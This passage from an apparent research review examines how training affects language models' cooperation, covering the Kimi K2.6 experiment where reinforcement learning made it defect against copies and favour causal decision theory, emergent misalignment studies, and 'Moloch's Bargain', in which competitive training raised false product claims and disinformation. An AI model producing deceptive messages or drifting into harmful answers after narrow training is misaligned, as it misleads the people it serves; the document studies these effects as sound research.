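Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models cooperate because of their constitutional training, in which a model learns to follow a set of written principles, but notes that observational data can't establish this. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also use different pretraining text, demonstrations, rewards and model sizes. One or more of these differences could explain a difference in last-round cooperation.

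Comparing one developer's models over time removes only some of the differences between them. In Affonso's data, the cooperation rate falls from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the much larger GPT-5.4, released later, cooperated 48.4% of the time. Much of the drop between the first two models may therefore be due to size rather than newer training methods.

Even two similar models from one developer can differ sharply for unknown reasons. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in a centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to stop and take 75% of a pot or continue and let it grow. In a version that ends in an equal split if nobody stops, GPT-5.1 always continued. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, stopped from the third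 turn onwards. Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have corrected a tendency to please users, but they could not test this.

*Coopshift* comes closer to isolating a cause because it compares successive checkpoints of the same model. But each stage changed the training data, the objective and the model's tendency to follow instructions together, and the model families used different methods. In one family with seven available stages, a late round of reward training on following instructions raised average cooperation in both single decisions and repeated play, although longer histories still lowered cooperation more than they had in the pretrained model.

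The design Kumar and colleagues used, with matched training for copies of one model, could isolate the effect of retaliation. An experimenter could train one set of copies on repeated games with partners who retaliate, train another on the same games with partners who ignore its moves, and leave a third untrained. All three sets would then play a game announced as one-shot, with the same payoffs, both with and without an instruction to maximise points.

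## When later training rewards defection

Developers rarely stop training a model once it cooperates. They may go on to train it on tasks unrelated to cooperation, or on tasks that reward exploiting a partner. A model's "cooperative disposition" can therefore mean that it cooperates in new settings, that it still cooperates after unrelated training, or that it still cooperates after training that rewarded defection. Almost all the tests described so far concern new settings. A model could pass all of them and still stop cooperating after a few dozen steps of further training.

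### Kimi K2.6 against its copies

In August 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Their report, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, prints all 32 prompts. Each prompt stated that another instance with the same weights was reading the same text. In some, two stallholders set prices or two captains decided how much to fish. In others, the model wrote a haiku, and mentioning a river counted as cooperating. No prompt used words such as "cooperate" or "defect", but Kimi still reliably recognised the game.

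Each player gained 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the cooperator lost 1 point, while the defector gained 2 points in half the prompts and 10 in the other half.

Kimi already had some tendency to cooperate with copies. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested the same model without any special training, telling it how similar its partner was, from 0% to 100%. Kimi defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity or put it at 0%, and switched sharply to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. This cooperation did not depend on retaliation, so the later experiment shows how opposing rewards affect cooperation based on similarity. Such rewards might affect cooperation learned in repeated games differently.

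At each training step, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers scored every answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Training then made answers that beat the group's average more likely, and the rest less likely. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate and the temptation is 2 points. A cooperator meets 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, while a defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors:

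cooperator's score = (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ −0.07

defector's score = (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.07

The group's average is 0.5, so training strengthens the defecting answers and weakens the cooperating ones. The same happens with any mixture. If *k* of *n* answers cooperate, defectors outscore cooperators by

[*k*(T − R) + (R − P) + (*n* − *k*)(P − S)] / (*n* − 1),

and every term in this sum is positive in a Prisoner's Dilemma. With these payoffs the gap is always 17/15, or about 1.13 points. Only when all 16 answers agree does the gap disappear, because then each answer equals the average and there is nothing to reinforce.

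The group's average is the share of answers that cooperate. It falls towards 0 during training, so the model earns less and less against itself.

### One model, sixteen answers

It may seem odd that a model should learn to do worse against itself when all the answers come from the same parameters. Let *p* be the probability that an answer cooperates and *q* the probability that its copy does. The answer's expected score works out to

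2*q* − *p*.

*p* and *q* are always equal because they belong to the same model, so the score is just *p*. A method that raised both together would therefore teach the model to cooperate every time.

The parameters are fixed within a group, so a cooperating answer is no more likely than a defecting one to be matched with a cooperative copy. Cooperating lowers an answer's own score by 1 point and raises the other 15 answers' scores by a total of 2 points. Those 2 points go equally to cooperators and defectors, so they don't affect which behavior training favors. The 1-point loss falls only on cooperators, so training favors defection.

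Training on raw scores, without subtracting the group's average, would still favour defection on average, but with more noise. Pairing off the answers, instead of using the unusual method of scoring each one against all the others, would also favour defection. Some cooperators would be matched with each other by luck and rewarded for it, but that luck would even out.

Training would favour cooperation if each answer received both players' combined points. In the example above, cooperators would then average 1.47 and defectors 0.53. A reply in the discussion below the report suggests that AI companies probably already reward teams of agents this way. A contract like those in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues would also make training favour cooperation. If every defector had to give its partner 2 points, cooperators would average 1 point and defectors 0.

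Training converged after 70 steps. In the printed answers to the stallholder prompt, Kimi kept its price at steps 1 and 35 because its copy would reason the same way. At step 70 it undercut the copy. It noted that repeated rounds might have been a reason to keep its price, but the fair lasted only one day. Perhaps the trained model would still cooperate in a repeated game, but the researchers did not test this.

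### From defecting to endorsing a theory

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the training would change Kimi's opinions as well as its moves. Under causal decision theory, the best action is the one with the best effects, holding fixed whatever it cannot influence. Under evidential decision theory, the best action is the one that would be the best news, including what it reveals about the choices of others. A causal reasoner therefore defects against a copy of itself, while an evidential reasoner usually cooperates.

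The evidential reasoner's choice depends on how much it already knows about itself. Suppose it thinks its own probability of cooperating is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Cooperating would raise its estimate of the chance that the copy cooperates to 2/3, and defecting would lower it to 1/3. It would then expect 1/3 of a point from cooperating and 2/3 from defecting, so it should defect. Researchers therefore can't tell which theory a model follows from its move against a copy, and have to ask about the theories separately.

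When asked which decision theory is correct, Kimi chose causal decision theory 3.4 times as often after training as before, with 1,000 samples. Another test used a benchmark of 130 questions whose answers can agree with causal decision theory, evidential decision theory, both or neither. After training, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and 2 moved the other way. Of those 24, only 3 concerned a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, while 7 involved someone who predicts the player's choice, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts and 3 were abstract.

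So the training changed answers about situations quite unlike its own games. The benchmark is weak evidence about abstract opinions, because both answers that moved towards evidential theory were abstract, which left a net change of only one abstract answer. The open question is better evidence about abstract opinions.

The new opinion also depended on wording. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi said yes in none of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where many users favour cooperating with copies, recommends irrational behaviour in this game, Kimi said no all 20 times, before and after training. It came to agree with the forum as it reasoned.

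The researchers claim only to have shown that such an effect is possible. They chose a very simple environment so that the effect would take little effort to observe, and they think companies are very unlikely to train their models on anything this close to the game. Training with several agents in more ordinary settings might also push models towards causal reasoning, and there could be far more of it, but the push would probably be weaker and noisier, and other training might easily override it. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

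Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no sign of such a drift. When asked the same open question, each named functional decision theory in all 100 samples. That theory is popular on LessWrong and is a rival to causal decision theory. One of the benchmark's developers thinks the trend among stronger models suggests that companies are not yet doing much of the relevant training.

The experiment compares Kimi with itself before training but has no run that rewarded cooperation in the same games, and the appendices only propose ways to prevent the effect. Without such a run, we can't tell whether Kimi's endorsement of causal theory rose because defecting earned more or because Kimi had spent 70 steps writing about game theory. Training Kimi on the prompts with a 2-point temptation, but rewarding the players' joint total, would help separate these explanations. If endorsement then fell, the reward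 must have mattered, and if it rose again, practice with such arguments would be the likelier cause.

### A partner that can detect the change

Cooperation in a one-shot game can survive selfish training. In the game from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* described in the first section, a player that starts to defect more gets less cooperation from its partner.

In a simple example, each of two policies cooperates if its measured difference from the other is no higher than its own threshold. This difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. Cooperating gives the other policy 3 points, and defecting gives the defector 1 point. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and earn 3 points each.

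Now one player lowers its threshold by 0.1. It then defects 20% of the time, because the threshold is 0.1 lower and the measured difference is 0.1 higher. The higher difference also makes its partner defect 10% of the time. The player gains 0.2 points from its own defections and loses 0.3 from its partner's, so lowering the threshold leaves it 0.1 points worse off.

The researchers then tested neural networks in a harder version of the game, where cooperating meant producing one complicated mathematical function and defecting meant producing another. Mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. After pretraining against exact copies and random networks (see the first section), two networks took turns training against each other, each maximising its own score.

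Of 28 pairs prepared this way, 26 ended up partly cooperating, and the average score across all 28 was −2.77. None of the 26 unprepared pairs cooperated even partly, and they averaged −5.26. The preparation was needed because a network gains nothing from cooperating with similar policies until its partner does the same. Even the prepared networks quickly lost some of the cooperation they had learned.

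Kimi's prompts also described a similar partner, but the description stayed the same whatever the model did, so a defecting answer did not make its copies any less likely to cooperate. In the threshold game, defecting would have made them less likely to cooperate, which is why the two experiments turned out differently even though both rewarded players only for their own points. The networks' rewards partly supported cooperation, so the cooperation that survived in them is not an example of a disposition lasting despite rewards that opposed it.

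A similarity score protects cooperation only if it predicts what the partner will do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, however, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise, while GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, including 100%. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of agents that predict their own behaviour as well as their surroundings, which lets them reason about similar agents and cooperate with them.

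### Does narrow social training change unrelated conduct?

Kimi's training changed its stated opinions. Whether training in competition or cooperation also changes how models behave in unrelated tasks is a separate question, and studies with poor controls can easily give a misleading answer.

The best-known case of such spread is emergent misalignment, in which GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a benchmark for measuring it with three safeguards: a comparison model fine-tuned on similar but harmless data, questions from outside the training domain, and a check that the model has not simply become less capable. The Kimi experiment has no such comparison model, but it meets the other two safeguards at least in part, since the drop in Kimi's skill at decision theory problems was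 barely distinguishable from noise.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote competing messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the models trained on the winners. Another model then checked the messages for problems such as false claims about a product. The rate of problems rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. For example, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The two exceptions were both for disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 6.6% with one training method and to 5.5% with the other.

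These results are weaker evidence of spread than the title suggests. El and Zou tested the models on new products, candidates and news stories, but only in the task each model had trained on. They also had no control trained on randomly chosen messages, which would show whether winning mattered. It can't have mattered much in one case, because Qwen's sales pitches were almost exactly as popular after the simpler training method as before, yet the share with false claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4%.

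Lu and colleagues used the better controls. Besides running the games described earlier, they asked their selfish and moral versions of GPT-4o about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or other people. In their answers, both versions approved of cars that save the most lives, but the selfish version was less willing to buy one when family members would be at risk. The moral version gave the same answer whoever was on board. The untrained model's answers consistently put others before itself.

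Both versions were trained in the same way on the same kind of game, so the difference between them must come from the preferences in the examples rather than from fine-tuning itself. This is fairly good evidence that training on economic games can affect choices in a quite different task. However, it covers only the models' stated buying choices, and only training on worked examples rather than on points alone.

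Fine-tuning can change how much a model cooperates without reducing its general ability at other tasks, as Liu and colleagues found with a Mistral-7B model they made more cooperative.

Playing games can also change a model's answers without changing its weights. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), four models filled in personality questionnaires before and after playing repeated social dilemmas in groups of three. With ordinary instructions, their answers became more antisocial afterward. The games were only in the models' context, so the effect should disappear in a new conversation.

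### How much defection it takes

Cooperation can fade for lack of reinforcement only if training continues, because a model with fixed weights doesn't forget. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) modelled this mathematically in *Alignment by Socialization*. Their agent chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and learns from how often its environment has rewarded each. It learns first among people who sometimes reward it for following the rule, then in a sandbox that rewards only completing the task.

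Suppose, to simplify, that the agent picks each action in proportion to how often it has seen that action rewarded. After 100 experiences, 90 of which rewarded following the rule, it follows the rule 90% of the time. It then takes 80 sandbox experiences that reward breaking the rule to bring this down to 50%. An agent with 1,000 earlier experiences in the same proportion would need 800. More earlier experience therefore makes rule-following last longer, but violations increase well before the agent's usual behaviour changes. After only 20 sandbox experiences, the first agent breaks the rule 25% of the time, up from 10%.

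This protection depends on the agent remembering all its experiences. If it remembers only the last 50, then 50 rounds in the sandbox erase the rule completely, however long the agent followed it before. Unrelated experiences could also push out the old lessons. Brennan and colleagues found that retaining experience mattered for small neural networks too, but they have only proposed a test on language models.

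More past training may not make a language model's cooperation proportionally harder to remove. Kimi had learned from an enormous amount of text, yet it learned to defect in 70 training steps involving fewer than 36,000 answers. The selfish agents that Tennant and colleagues retrained also gave up their strategy once the reward changed. But as far as the researchers report, nobody had trained Kimi specifically to cooperate with copies of itself, so its cooperation may have been unusually easy to remove.

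The swings Affonso found between model generations don't settle this question, because a new generation may differ from the last in much more than the rewards used in its later training.

A direct test would compare two models that cooperate equally often in a one-shot game, only one of which learned to do so through repeated play. Experimenters would train some copies of each model on unrelated problems and reward other copies for defecting. Testing the copies at intervals would show whether cooperation lasts longer in the model that learned it through repeated play. Experimenters would then reward cooperation again to see whether the earlier learning had been erased, since a model that recovers cooperation unusually fast has probably kept some of what it learned.

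### Leaving nothing to reinforce

Group-relative scoring cannot teach a model to defect if it never tries defecting. The researchers who trained Kimi suggest using this as a defence against learning to defect. A model could work out which policy would be best if all its copies followed it, then follow that policy. With a 2-point temptation, that policy is to cooperate every time, so all the answers in a group would score the same and training would not change the model.

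The defence has to be almost perfect. If the model defected once in a thousand answers, a run as long as Kimi's would contain about 36 defections. Training would also reinforce each one more strongly than in an evenly divided group. A lone defector among 15 cooperators scores 2 points against an average of 0.94, an advantage of 1.06, compared with an advantage of 0.57 when half the answers defect.

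It also fails if the temptation is large enough. The researchers point out that with a temptation of 4 points, copies that cooperate with probability *p* earn an average of 3*p* − 2*p*², which is highest when *p* is 75%. A model following this best common policy would defect a quarter of the time, so training would have plenty of defections to reinforce. By the same calculation, the best common policy for the 10-point temptation in half of Kimi's own prompts is to cooperate only about 56% of the time.

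The researchers also consider instructing the model to use causal reasoning during this training. The model might then attribute its defections to the instruction and stop defecting once the instruction is gone. They warn that the instruction could backfire by causing more defections, which training would then reinforce.

Brennan and colleagues discuss the more drastic option of prohibiting an action outright, so that no later experience can bring it back. This makes sense when a single violation would be disastrous, but a mistaken prohibition can be harmful because the agent cannot unlearn it. In Kimi's prompts with the 10-point temptation, for example, each copy would earn 1 point if the model could never defect, whereas copies following the best common policy would average about 2.5.
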